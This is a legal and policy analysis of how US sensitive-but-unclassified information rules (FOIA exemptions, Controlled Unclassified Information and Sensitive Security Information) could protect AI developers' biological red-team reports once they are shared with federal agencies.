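# Protecting AI Biological Risk Reports Without Classifying Them: Lessons from US Sensitive-but-Unclassified Information Rules

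## How the US government withholds information that is not classified

Sensitive-but-unclassified information is information that the US government holds and restricts without classifying it. Examples include airport screening procedures and the weak points of chemical plants and water systems. An attacker could use this information to hurt people, but the government cannot simply classify it because most of the people who need it for their work, such as airline staff, plant managers and local fire chiefs, have no security clearance. Over several decades, Congress and the agencies have written separate sets of rules for these cases.

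AI companies now produce material that raises the same difficulty. Before releasing a model, a developer may ask specialists to test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Their results are called red-team findings, meaning results from testing that deliberately tries to make an AI model give harmful help. The government has good reason to want these findings because it has to prepare for biological attacks. But once a company gives such a report to a federal agency, the report becomes a government record, and US law presumes that anyone may read government records.

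### The presumption of disclosure

That assumption comes from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. Anyone may ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason. The agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency must release any other parts it can reasonably separate. A requester who is refused can sue, and the agency must then prove in court that the exemption applies.

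The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 generally allows agencies to withhold an exempt record only if they can foresee harm from releasing it. The Act turned a policy of some earlier administrations into law, as a Department of the Interior memo on the standard explains. The harm must be to the interest that the particular exemption protects, which matters a good deal for business records.

FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so no one can use it to obtain test results held solely by a developer. Once the developer shares them with an agency, FOIA covers them, because the duty to disclose includes records that private parties give the government as well as those that officials write. Judge Anthony Johnstone (2025) restated this rule for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*.

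An exemption allows an agency to refuse a request for a record but, with some exceptions, does not require it to. It also does not determine which officials may read the record, what they may do with it, or what happens if one of them leaks it.

### Why danger alone does not exempt a record

None of the nine exemptions covers a record simply because its release would be dangerous. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), whose facts resemble the problem of a hazardous test report.

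The Navy stores weapons, ammunition and explosives on Indian Island, a base in Puget Sound in Washington State. It calculates minimum distances between explosives so that one blast does not set off another, and it maps the effects of hypothetical explosions. Glen Milner, who lived in the area, asked for all of this data in 2003 and 2004. The Navy refused, saying that disclosure would threaten the base and the community around it. Both sides had good reasons, because the maps would help a terrorist choose a target but would also show residents whether their homes were in range.

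The Navy based its refusal on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". It could apply this exemption to blast maps because a 1981 appeals court decision, *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms*, had stretched it to mostly internal documents whose release would create a significant risk that people could get around the law. Lawyers called this reading "High 2", and agencies came to rely heavily on Exemption 2. According to figures from outside groups, cited in Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court, use of Exemption 2 rose 344 percent between 1998 and 2006, compared with 83 percent for exemptions overall, and departments invoked it more than 72,000 times in 2009.

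Eight of the nine justices rejected the High 2 reading. Kagan wrote that "personnel" refers to human resources, such as hiring, pay and work rules, and that charts of explosions are unrelated to these. The Court accepted the Navy's claim that disclosure would undermine the safe storage of munitions, but ruled against the Navy because "Congress has not enacted the FOIA exemption the Government desires". Justice Stephen Breyer dissented; he would have kept the reading that many lower courts had followed for thirty years.

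Kagan listed other ways the government could protect the maps. It could classify them, which would bring them under Exemption 1, or rely on another statute that protects them, under Exemption 3. It could also try Exemption 7(F), which covers law enforcement records whose release might endanger someone's life or safety. If none of these worked, it could ask Congress for help. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result and wrote separately to encourage the use of Exemption 7(F). He argued that records compiled for "law enforcement purposes" include those that officials use to prevent crime and keep a site secure. The majority left that point to the lower courts.

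The Navy argued for withholding under Exemption 7(F), as Alito had suggested, but Congress acted before that argument was resolved. In December 2011, nine months after the ruling, Congress passed a defense bill that let the Department of Defense withhold "critical infrastructure security information" under Exemption 3, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The danger of releasing the information became a basis for withholding it only after Congress had written a statute about that kind of danger.

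### What classification requires

Exemption 1 protects records that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. Classified information is national security information open only to people with a clearance and a need to know it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must concern a subject listed in the order. And the official must be able to identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

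A company's biological test results could well meet the conditions on subject and damage, since the list of subjects includes the development, production and use of weapons of mass destruction. But they normally fail the condition on ownership. A developer that tests its own model with its own staff and money owns the information it produces. Giving an agency a copy does not change this, because the order defines control as the *originating* agency's power to regulate access to the information. An agency could still classify its own analysis of the company's findings, or the results of tests it paid a contractor to run. The well-known exception to the ownership rule is nuclear weapons design data, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts no matter who produces it, but biology has no equivalent statute.

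Even where classification is lawful, it shuts out most of the people who could act on a finding. The engineers who would repair the model seldom hold clearances, and neither do most academic biologists. Kagan noted in *Milner* that an agency can generally wait for a FOIA request before it weighs that drawback and classifies a document. This option is less useful when the government may have no power to classify the document.

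### Exemption 3: a statute that says so

Exemption 3 covers records that another federal statute specifically protects from disclosure. The statute must leave the agency no discretion about withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of material to withhold. An agency's own regulation, policy, or cover-page marking is not enough.

The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists laws that courts have accepted, which protect subjects as varied as census returns, patent applications, technical data with military uses and the locations of significant caves. One of these laws, the National Construction Safety Team Act, comes unusually close to a general safety exemption. It governs federal investigations of building failures and protects information received in an investigation if the director in charge finds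 that disclosing it "might jeopardize public safety". A federal district court accepted it as an Exemption 3 statute in 2011. The Act applies only to those investigations, but it shows that Congress can make danger the criterion for withholding information.

A statute of this kind enacted after October 28, 2009 must also specifically cite the Exemption 3 paragraph of FOIA to qualify, according to the Department of Justice's *Congress Passes Amendment to Exemption 3 of the FOIA*. The aim, according to the title of an earlier version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *OPEN FOIA Act of 2009* (2009), was "an open and deliberative process in Congress". Members would see that they were voting for secrecy. A law journal article summarized by FOIA Advisor, a FOIA news site, calls the rule "needless" and argues for repeal. While the rule stands, a confidentiality clause that omits the citation can become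 law but will not qualify under Exemption 3.

### Exemption 4: business secrets

A company without a special statute to protect its information will usually rely on Exemption 4, which covers two categories. The first is trade secrets, which courts define narrowly as secrets tied to making a product. The second is commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that the agency obtained from a person (a term that includes companies). Most disputes concern the second category, and each of its terms has its own case law.

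The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for the food-stamp sales of every store in the country. Since 1974 courts had generally allowed an agency to withhold such figures only if release would probably cause the business "substantial competitive harm" or make it harder for the government to get information in future. After a trial, a district judge found that the stores might suffer some harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, Justice Neil Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the Supreme Court that the competitive-harm test had no basis in the statute. The Court read "confidential" to mean private or secret, and held that information qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to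 the government under an assurance of privacy.

The owner must in every case keep the information secret, but the words "at least" leave open whether the government must also have given an assurance of privacy. Gorsuch did not decide this, because the stores had received one. Lower courts have since split. According to the Department of Justice guide to the exemption, the federal district court in Washington, D.C. has treated a missing assurance as one factor among several, while other decisions have assumed that some assurance is necessary. The assurance can be implicit, but courts have held that the claim of confidentiality fails if the agency has announced that it will publish the material. A cautious submitter (the company or other body that gives information to the government) will ask for the assurance in writing.

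It has become harder to show that information is "commercial", at least in the West. In the 2025 case, Johnstone ruled on 16,755 reports in which 4,141 federal contractors counted their employees by job type, sex and race. The Labor Department argued that headcounts reveal how much work a contractor can sell. Johnstone held that this link was too indirect, and that information is commercial if it was made to be bought and sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. NT Lakis reports that the department missed the deadline for seeking Supreme Court review and the ruling took effect. It binds federal courts in California, where most of the large AI developers have their headquarters. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. has interpreted "commercial" more broadly. It treated safety reports from a nonprofit body of nuclear plant operators as commercial because the member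 companies' fortunes could depend on them, though in 2023 it added that information must be commercial in itself. A district court there held in 2013 that damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial.

The words "obtained from a person" exclude information the government generates itself. This distinction matters whenever officials test a private product, and it can be a fine one. In 1969 a New York court ruled that Exemption 4 did not cover the Veterans Administration's test data on hearing aids, because the agency had obtained only the devices from outside and had tested them with its own staff and equipment. Yet in 2004 the Ninth Circuit found that federal inspectors' notes on the color, size and sugar content of raisins, made on visits to a processing plant, did qualify.

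The foreseeable-harm test of 2016 has brought back part of what Gorsuch removed. The federal appeals court in New York and the district court in Washington look for harm to the submitter's commercial interests, while one district judge in California has treated the loss of privacy as harm enough. Law.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 ruling in which a judge let the government withhold documents that the meat company Tyson Foods had submitted to win approval for a "climate-friendly" beef label, and found that competitive harm was reasonably foreseeable. The test does not cover whether a stranger could use the record to hurt people, so when Exemption 4 keeps a dangerous document private, as it sometimes will, the reason is the document's commercial value.

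### Labels without law

Well before *Milner*, agencies routinely protected sensitive documents with their own labels. The most common was "For Official Use Only", and others included "Sensitive But Unclassified", "Limited Official Use" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive". Each agency wrote its own handling rules, or wrote none, so the same label could require a locked cabinet at one agency and very little at another. Officials who received another department's document often had to guess how to handle it.

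None of these labels exempted a document from FOIA. To refuse a request, an agency still had to find a ground in the statute, and for internal manuals and security plans that ground had often been High 2. *Milner* eliminated High 2, and the Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* explained the alternatives to agencies. By then the White House had ordered a government-wide system, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), to replace the labels.

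### Five questions for any protective regime

A regime that protects unclassified information has to do more than block FOIA requests, and existing regimes differ widely in how much more they do. Asking five questions about each regime shows these differences.

1. **What does it cover?** A definition in law decides which records qualify. If it is loose, officials and companies will be tempted into over-marking, which means putting a protective label on information that does not meet the definition.
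2. **Who applies the label?** It may be the company that wrote the document, the agency that received it, or a company whose claim the agency then checks.
3. **Who gets access?** Some rules demand training or a background check, and most demand a need to know. The answer decides whether outside scientists and rival companies can learn of a danger in time to respond.
4. **What uses are barred?** A use restriction limits what the government or a litigant may do with information, as distinct from who may see it. Without one, a company may fear that a candid report will come back as evidence in an enforcement case or a lawsuit.
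5. **What happens after a breach?** The penalty may be a fine, prosecution, the loss of a job or nothing at all, and it may fall on officials but leave private recipients alone.

### A sample report

To illustrate these questions, suppose that a developer, before releasing a new model, hires biologists and security testers to see whether the model could help someone cause biological harm. The developer then sends a federal agency a report with four parts: overall scores, the method that defeated the safeguards, transcripts of the harmful answers, and its planned fixes.

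The scores show how often the model refused dangerous requests, by broad topic. SecureBio, a nonprofit biosecurity group, has already published comparable figures for 52 models in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The most cautious refused almost all of the dangerous prompts and the least cautious fewer than one in ten, and scores changed within three months as developers changed their safeguards. Buyers, legislators and rival developers can all use such numbers, and without them the public has only a company's word that its model is safe. But someone who wants to cause harm can also use a ranking to choose a model. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) considered this risk serious enough to leave their test model unnamed in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, because it had refused so little. SecureBio names the models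 it tests but shares its test prompts only with developers and verified researchers who request them. SecureBio's choice seems better for most models, because anyone with an account can test whether a model refuses. Publishing a named model's score for one narrow topic would require more care.

The method section explains how the testers got past the model's refusals. Releasing it too early would let other people do the same, possibly on other models whose developers do not know about the technique. Those developers have the greatest need to read the section. Independent researchers would also benefit, because without it they cannot check whether the weakness was real or whether a later repair worked. Release would be much less harmful once the affected developers have fixed their systems, although copies of a model that people have already downloaded may remain vulnerable.

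Waiting does much less to reduce the danger of releasing the transcripts, because they contain the harmful answers in full, and dangerous biological information stays useful after the model that produced it has been repaired or retired. The answers vary in how harmful they are, and a wrong or vague one might do no damage. Ackerman and colleagues had 15 specialists grade 942 responses, including on how hazardous each would be to public safety if it became public. The public benefits from the transcripts because they allow a check on the developer's judgment. A company could exaggerate a danger or play it down, and only an expert who reads the answers can tell. A small group of experts could do this on everyone else's behalf.

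Until the planned repair dates pass, the list of fixes shows what is still broken, and a detailed entry may reveal how the safeguards work. After that, the list is the part of the report that outsiders can use to hold the developer to its promises to the government, by comparing them with what it did.

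## Controlled Unclassified Information

President Obama created the Controlled Unclassified Information system in November 2010 by signing Executive Order 13556. The system replaces the labels that agencies had each invented with one set of categories and markings. The order put the National Archives in charge, and the Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) runs the system alongside its older job of overseeing classification. The detailed regulation, 32 CFR Part 2002, took effect in November 2016.

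The CUI system covers every executive agency. An agency that wants to restrict a developer's biological test report without classifying it has to use a CUI marking, because the order allows no other marking.

### What qualifies

A sensitive document qualifies as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control that kind of information. ISOO publishes the accepted authorities in an online registry, grouped into dozens of categories. Many of these have little to do with security. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, they cover subjects as varied as campaign funds, water assessments and agency responses to congressional oversight. The registry also includes Sensitive Security Information, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information and Protected Critical Infrastructure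 Information, each with its own rules.

Under the order, officials must leave information unmarked if they have significant doubt about whether it qualifies. In 2005, an official could stamp "For Official Use Only" on almost anything. Today a document on a dangerous subject is just unclassified if no law, regulation or policy covers it. An agency that finds such a gap can ask for a new category. *ISOO Notices*, the Information Security Oversight Office's list of guidance in force, includes 2018 procedures for establishing categories and for provisional categories.

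A CUI category can be based on an agency's own regulation, whereas Exemption 3 of FOIA requires a statute. A document can therefore qualify as CUI and still not be exempt from disclosure under FOIA.

The handling rules for CUI depend on the authority that requires its protection. If the authority calls for protection but gives no handling instructions, the information is CUI Basic, and holders follow the standard rules in Part 2002. If the authority sets its own handling rules, the information is CUI Specified, and holders follow those rules, using the standard ones to fill any gaps. Some Specified rules are much stricter than the standard ones, but the label does not mean that the information is more secret.

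The CUI Basic rules are modest. People must keep a CUI document behind at least one physical barrier, such as a locked door or drawer, when they are not using it. Federal computer systems that hold CUI must meet at least a "moderate" standard of confidentiality. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) explains that this standard is for data whose exposure could have significant consequences but not catastrophic damage. That standard seems too low for transcripts in which a model gives real help with a biological weapon. An agency may set a higher one for its own systems or, by agreement, for other organizations' systems, but the rules do not require it to.

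### Who may see it and what they may do with it

No one needs a clearance to read CUI. Access must instead further a "lawful government purpose", meaning any activity that the US government recognizes as within its own legal powers or those of another body, such as a state police force. Giving access to a university scientist or an engineer at a rival AI company can meet this requirement. The regulation encourages agencies to share CUI for such purposes unless the law that the category is based on forbids it.

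That openness suits the method section of the sample report, which other developers need to protect their own models, but it suits the transcripts less well. For the transcripts, the agency could add a limited dissemination control, an extra marking that narrows the audience. Agencies must choose these controls from ISOO's list. "FED ONLY" limits a document to federal employees, and "FEDCON" admits contractors as well. Another control limits a document to the people or organizations on an attached list, which could keep the transcripts within a small group of experts.

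The general CUI rules do not bar agencies from using a candid report against the company that submitted it. Enforcing the law is a government purpose, so an agency could pass the report to a regulator investigating the company. A company that wants to prevent this must rely on the law underlying the report's particular CUI category or get a written promise.

### Marking, decontrol and challenges

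Each page of a CUI document carries a banner, which at its simplest reads "CUI". If the category is Specified, officials add an abbreviation for it, so the banner for Sensitive Security Information begins "CUI//SP-SSI". They add another abbreviation if they have limited dissemination. The document must also identify the agency that designated it. If someone forgets the banner, the information is still CUI, and anyone who knows it is CUI must protect it.

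Agencies should "decontrol" information as soon as practicable once it no longer needs protection. They can do this by decision or by setting a date or event in advance. Decontrol releases holders from the CUI rules but does not authorize public release, which still requires the agency's ordinary review.

Anyone who lawfully holds a CUI document can challenge its marking if they believe in good faith that it is wrong. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, give a timetable for its answer and protect the challenger from retaliation. The holder must keep following the marking until the agency answers. Outside scientists who received the sample report under an agreement could use this procedure, but a journalist who has never seen the report would have to make a FOIA request instead.

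Penalties for misuse vary by category. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026), sanctions come from the laws, regulations or policies underlying each category, and agency heads may also discipline their own staff where they have that power. If those laws, regulations or policies set no penalty, a private recipient who leaks a document may face no more than a claim for breach of contract.

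### How the duties reach companies

Part 2002 binds federal agencies, and it applies to companies and universities mostly through contracts and other written agreements. An agreement to share CUI must require the recipient to handle it in accordance with the order and the regulation, and to report any failure to do so.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, wrote the standard for protecting CUI on recipients' computers outside the government, Special Publication 800-171. The version used in Defense Department contracts has 110 requirements, on matters such as who can log in, how the company encrypts data, what activity it records and how it responds to an intrusion. Defense contractors must also report cyber incidents that affect CUI within 72 hours.

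For years contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. In late 2023 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed five audits from the previous five years and reported that contracting officials had repeatedly failed to verify that contractors met the NIST requirements. The department's remedy is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. A company that handles CUI generally has to show that it meets all 110 requirements, either by assessing itself or by hiring an accredited assessor, depending on the contract. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that officials were reviewing contractors' comments before revising the program.

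Civilian agencies have no common contract clause for CUI, but a rule proposed in January 2025 would give them one. Agencies would list the CUI in each contract on a standard form, and contractors would report suspected incidents within eight hours. ISOO calls the clause "a key element" in implementing the CUI system. The rule was under interagency review in August 2025 and nearing completion by October 2026. Until it takes effect, a civilian agency that shares CUI with an AI company has to draft much of the agreement itself.

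These rules do not make a company's own secrets CUI. The regulation's definition covers information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on the government's behalf. It excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or the company created it for one.

Suppose the developer in the example pays for its own tests and stores the results on its own servers. Those results are not CUI, however dangerous they are. If the developer sends a copy to an agency, the agency's copy can become CUI, provided a category covers it. The developer's original stays outside the system, and an employee who leaks it breaks no CUI rule. If the agency instead hires a contractor to run the tests, the contractor produces the results on the government's behalf, so they can be CUI from the moment they exist.

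### Why the marking does not defeat a FOIA request

Under the 2010 order, the "mere fact" that information has a CUI designation has no bearing on decisions under any law that requires its release. The regulation applies this to FOIA by requiring officials to look at a record's content and the exemptions, whether or not the record has a CUI marking. Officials also may not cite FOIA as the authority for a CUI category, which would make the argument circular.

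An agency that received a FOIA request for the sample report would therefore review it afresh. It might be able to withhold the method section under Exemption 4, but the CUI banner would not help the agency in court. A marking is more useful to a FOIA officer when its category is based on a nondisclosure statute, because it points to a law that may qualify under Exemption 3.

Although the marking has no force under FOIA, the Pentagon has tried to use it against reporters. In fall 2025 it issued a press pass policy under which, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it claimed the power to revoke a journalist's credentials merely for soliciting CUI and other information. Nearly all the reporters based there gave up their offices instead of signing, and the *New York Times* sued. The Reporters Committee, which supported the lawsuit, argued that the meaning of CUI is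 unclear and very broad. Reporters would find it hard to avoid asking for CUI because the category covers so much ordinary government business.

### Fourteen years of adoption

Agencies have been slow to adopt the system. ISOO gave agencies until December 31, 2020 to issue a CUI policy and until December 31, 2021 to put physical and computer safeguards in place. It then asked 15 cabinet-level departments and 67 other agencies about their progress as of the end of fiscal 2024. Fifty percent had completed a policy, 51 percent had completed physical safeguards, and 41 percent had completed safeguards for their information systems. On each measure, 5 percent were noncompliant and the rest were still working on it.

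ISOO gives two reasons for the delay. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted agencies as the first deadline approached. In June 2022, the National Security Council began a review that might have revised or replaced the 2010 order, and many agencies slowed or stopped work while they waited for new rules. The review continued through 2024 without producing new rules.

The agencies that might receive or help assess an AI biological report were at very different stages. The dates in this table are the agencies' own forecasts, as ISOO published them.

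| Agency | CUI policy | Physical safeguards | Information systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Defense | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Energy | Complete | Complete | January 2027 |
| Homeland Security | Complete | Complete | No date set |
| Health and Human Services | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2026 |
| National Archives | January 2026 | Complete | January 2026 |

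The Commerce Department, which houses the federal center that tests advanced AI models, had finished all three tasks. The Department of Health and Human Services, which has much of the government's biological expertise, had finished none. Even the National Archives had not completed its own policy, fourteen years after the president put it in charge of the system. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not expect to complete its policy until the end of 2029.

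### Marking errors at the Defense Department

The agencies reported all of these figures themselves, and an agency can finish its policy without its staff following it. The Defense Department reported that it had completed everything, but its inspector general has found marking errors in a large share of the documents auditors have examined.

The Department of Defense requires the first page of every CUI document to carry a block of text identifying the category, the office responsible and any limit on dissemination. In a 2023 audit, the inspector general's staff examined 300 documents and found that 48 percent had no such block. The department's components, checking their own documents, found it missing from only 9 percent of more than 48,000 documents from 2023 and 11 percent of 26,000 from 2024. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination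 Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2026) concludes that the problem is more pervasive than the components' count suggests. The true rate is uncertain, because the auditors did not use a statistical sample and the components were reviewing their own work.

The inspector general also re-examined documents from four evaluations of military aid to Ukraine. These included 40 types of document from one originator that supported one operation. Twenty-eight types had no block or still carried the old "For Official Use Only" label. The other 12 all limited dissemination, and eight of them used FED ONLY or FEDCON.

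Staff may have chosen these limits by habit, and the department's training made the habit worse. One training aid on its website suggested that documents with either marking could go to Congress, but another page there defined both markings in a way that excluded Congress. Staff who wanted no extra limit could not tell whether to write "None" or "N/A" or leave the line blank. Marking guidance implied that a blank was acceptable, but the department counted blanks as errors.

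The department agreed to make "None" the default and corrected its website. As of January 2026, it still had to revise its main CUI instruction, its marking guide and its mandatory training course. Seven of the eight recommendations from the 2023 audit also remained open.

Both types of error could do damage with an AI finding. Without a proper block, the next official to receive the transcripts might not know how carefully to guard them. Reflexively marking the method section FED ONLY would keep it from the developers who could fix the weakness.

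Even a correct marking does little to protect information once an official moves it off government systems. The inspector general's work on markings grew out of a wider December 2025 evaluation of official business conducted on messaging services that the department does not control. In a companion report that month, the inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had breached department policy by sending details of coming air strikes in Yemen from a personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Those details matched material that military commanders had classified, so this was not a typical CUI case, but the policy covers all nonpublic department information, including CUI.

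### The September 2026 notices

ISOO tried to restart the system on September 2, 2026, when its director, Michael Thomas, signed two notices. The first withdrew the expired deadlines and the 2022 guidance tied to the National Security Council's review, so agencies can no longer cite that review as a reason to wait. It contains no new deadline because ISOO holds that the 2010 order already requires every agency to have a working program.

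Under the notice, each agency's program must have a senior official in charge, train everyone who handles CUI and inspect itself at least once a year. All CUI must carry a specific date or event on which control ends. For the list of planned fixes in the sample report, that event could be the completion of the fixes. When an agency rules on a challenge to a marking, it must tell everyone authorized to hold the document, so that other copies do not keep the wrong marking.

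Agencies must also give their main contractors much clearer instructions. For any contract that involves CUI, the agency must identify which of the information it supplies is CUI and explain how to recognize CUI that the contractor produces, how to challenge a marking, how to report misuse and what the penalties are. This would help an AI testing company under federal contract, which would otherwise have to guess which of its results were CUI.

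The other notice restates when an agency may waive the rules. The regulation allows three types of waiver, according to *ISOO Notices 2026-07* (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office's summary of both documents. An agency may, within narrow limits, leave CUI unmarked while it stays inside the agency, and may do the same for material that predates the system. It may also waive requirements in exigent circumstances. ISOO will check agencies' use of waivers through their annual reports.

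### The Pentagon's proposal for a FOIA exemption

On June 25, 2026, the Defense Department asked Congress to let it withhold some CUI from FOIA requesters. Its draft law, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, would allow the Secretary of Defense to exempt CUI that revealed vulnerabilities in defense operations or programs, if exploiting them would probably cause significant disruption or damage. The Secretary would have to determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh the harm to the department. The public could obtain the determination and its reasons on request. State and local governments that received such information could not release it, even if their own laws required them to.

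The department argues that current law is inconsistent because a statute prevents disclosure of some CUI categories but not others. Officials may therefore have to release one document and withhold another that reveals a similar weakness. The department believes a single rule would be simpler and would keep useful information from adversaries. The law that Congress passed after the *Milner* ruling does leave a gap, since it covers only critical infrastructure security information. The department cannot sensibly classify everything else, because some documents, such as a repair manual that reveals a vehicle's weak points, have to be available to mechanics.

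The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2021 that the department had made similar requests every year since 2015, covering unclassified military tactics and other subjects, and that Congress had rejected them each time.

In *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department’s proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026), 42 signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Society of Professional Journalists, urged the House oversight committee to reject the new version. They pointed out that CUI includes health evaluations, reviews of contractors' performance and safety reports on military housing. They also argued that the existing exemptions are enough, since the department can classify anything whose release would endanger national defense. They wrote that the Secretary would tend to use the new power to avoid embarrassment.

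The Reporters Committee focused on the Secretary's power to decide all three conditions of the proposed exemption. The Secretary could designate information as CUI, judge the harm, and judge the public interest. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and classified records are supposed to become public over time, but the proposed exemption has no such limits.

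The draft's definition of CUI offers some protection against this because it covers only information that is "properly designated" under the 2010 order. But the order allows designations based on any law that permits agencies to control information, and the draft would itself be such a law. The Secretary could argue that a designation under the new power was proper for that reason alone. This supports the critics' concern about discretion. Their claim that the existing exemptions are enough is less convincing because it doesn't account for the records that *Milner* left exposed.

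The draft also refers only to FOIA as a whole and fails to cite the Exemption 3 paragraph, as a new secrecy statute must. A requester could argue in court that the statute does not qualify for the exemption, although Congress could easily add the citation.

The proposal would do little to protect AI biological findings even if Congress passed it. It covers weaknesses in the Defense Department's own operations and programs, and a report on a company's model would seldom reveal such weaknesses.

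By early December 2026 the proposal had not become law. It was most likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee had reported its version of the bill on June 15, ten days before the department sent the proposal, and the House passed its own on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Nine days after the House vote, the coalition was still asking Congress to keep the proposal out of the bill, which suggests that the House had not included it. In September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *POGO’s FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited*. Those negotiations gave the department another chance to have the proposal added.

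## Sensitive Security Information in transportation

Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is information whose release would harm transportation security, such as airport screening procedures or which flights carry armed air marshals. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Homeland Security agency that screens airline passengers, runs the system. SSI is now a CUI category, but it is decades older than CUI and stronger, because a statute protects it from FOIA requests and its rules apply directly to many private companies, whether or not they have a government contract.

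Congress created the first version of the Sensitive Security Information rule in 1974, after a series of hijackings and bomb plots early that decade. The law let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibit the release of information that would endanger air travelers, regardless of FOIA. The FAA widened its rule after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and Congress gave the power to the new TSA after the September 11 attacks, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014). Later amendments extended the rule to ships, ports and surface transport such as railroads.

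In 1997 the FAA defended broad secrecy by arguing that sophisticated criminals collect seemingly minor details to work out how a whole security program operates. The argument has some merit, but officials can use it to withhold almost anything.

### What counts as SSI

The governing statute is section 114(r) in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 114*. It directs the head of TSA to write regulations prohibiting the disclosure of information "obtained or developed in carrying out security" if he or she decides that disclosure would invade someone's privacy without good reason, reveal a trade secret or confidential business information, or be "detrimental to the security of transportation".

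The regulation, TSA's *49 CFR 1520*, lists 16 types of SSI, which this table groups by subject.

| Subject | Types of SSI |
|---|---|
| Plans and orders | Security programs and contingency plans; security directives; circulars warning of threats |
| Threats | Threat information, including how the government obtained it |
| Weaknesses | Vulnerability assessments; details of inspections and investigations; security of critical federal data systems |
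| Defenses | Specifications for detection and communications equipment; security measures, such as air marshal deployments; screening procedures and test results; training materials |
| People and places | Names of certain security staff; lists of critical assets |
| Business and research | Confidential business information; research on transportation security |
| Anything else | Other information that TSA or the Secretary of Transportation determines to be SSI |

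Information of a listed type is SSI even if no one has marked it, unless TSA decides otherwise in writing. Under the final type, TSA can add information not covered elsewhere on the list, including at another agency's request, as long as it meets the test in the statute.

Vulnerability assessments are the closest match to an AI company's red-team findings. The rule covers an assessment that a company writes itself if it will give the assessment to the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Transportation to support a federal security program. The company must then protect its own copy, which the general CUI rules do not require. If AI developers had to follow a rule like TSA's, an employee who leaked the sample report from the developer's own servers would break federal rules.

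The statute also bars officials from using the label to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection, such as basic research with no clear connection to transportation security. Congress added these limits in October 2009 by folding a bill into that year's Homeland Security spending law. The Congressional Budget Office expected them to cost nothing because agencies already followed the same standards, according to the U.S. Senate committee report on the bill, *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act*.

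### Who must protect it

Anyone who must follow the SSI rules is a "covered person". The term includes airlines, airports, ship and port operators, cargo screeners, companies that run airline reservation systems, and researchers on transportation security projects that the government funds or approves. It also includes their current and former employees and contractors, and the two federal departments.

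Covered persons must lock SSI away when they are not using it, mark every page, and destroy it when they no longer need it for security work. If they receive an unmarked document containing SSI, they must mark it and tell the sender. If they learn of a leak, they must promptly report it.

Covered persons may share SSI only with other covered persons who have a need to know. A person has a need to know if they require the information to carry out, supervise, or train for government-approved transportation security work, or to give a covered person technical or legal advice about security requirements. Government employees qualify if they need the information for their official duties. No one needs a clearance, but TSA can require a background check, and for some material it can limit access to specific people. It can also release SSI to someone outside these groups if it finds in writing that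 doing so would not harm transportation security.

These access rules would suit the sample report's method section better than its transcripts. If the law made AI developers covered persons, one company could send the method section to another's safety engineers without first negotiating a contract. An independent biologist who wanted to check the transcripts would probably need a government project or special permission.

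Part 1520 does not stop the government from using SSI against the company that supplied it. The rule even explains how TSA may show SSI to a company defending itself in an enforcement case. Airlines must submit their security programs, so TSA gets them even without a restriction on how it uses them. An AI developer whose reporting is voluntary could withhold a candid report.

The statute allows civil fines for leaks of up to $10,000 per violation, before adjustments for inflation, and counts each day as a separate violation. The department can impose up to $50,000 in total on an individual or small business and up to $400,000 on anyone else, and must go to court for more. It can also order a person to retrieve leaked SSI or stop disclosing it. Federal employees can lose their jobs, but no one can go to prison simply for breaking the SSI rules. A $400,000 fine would be trivial to a leading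 AI company, so the threat of penalties against individual employees would probably do more to prevent leaks.

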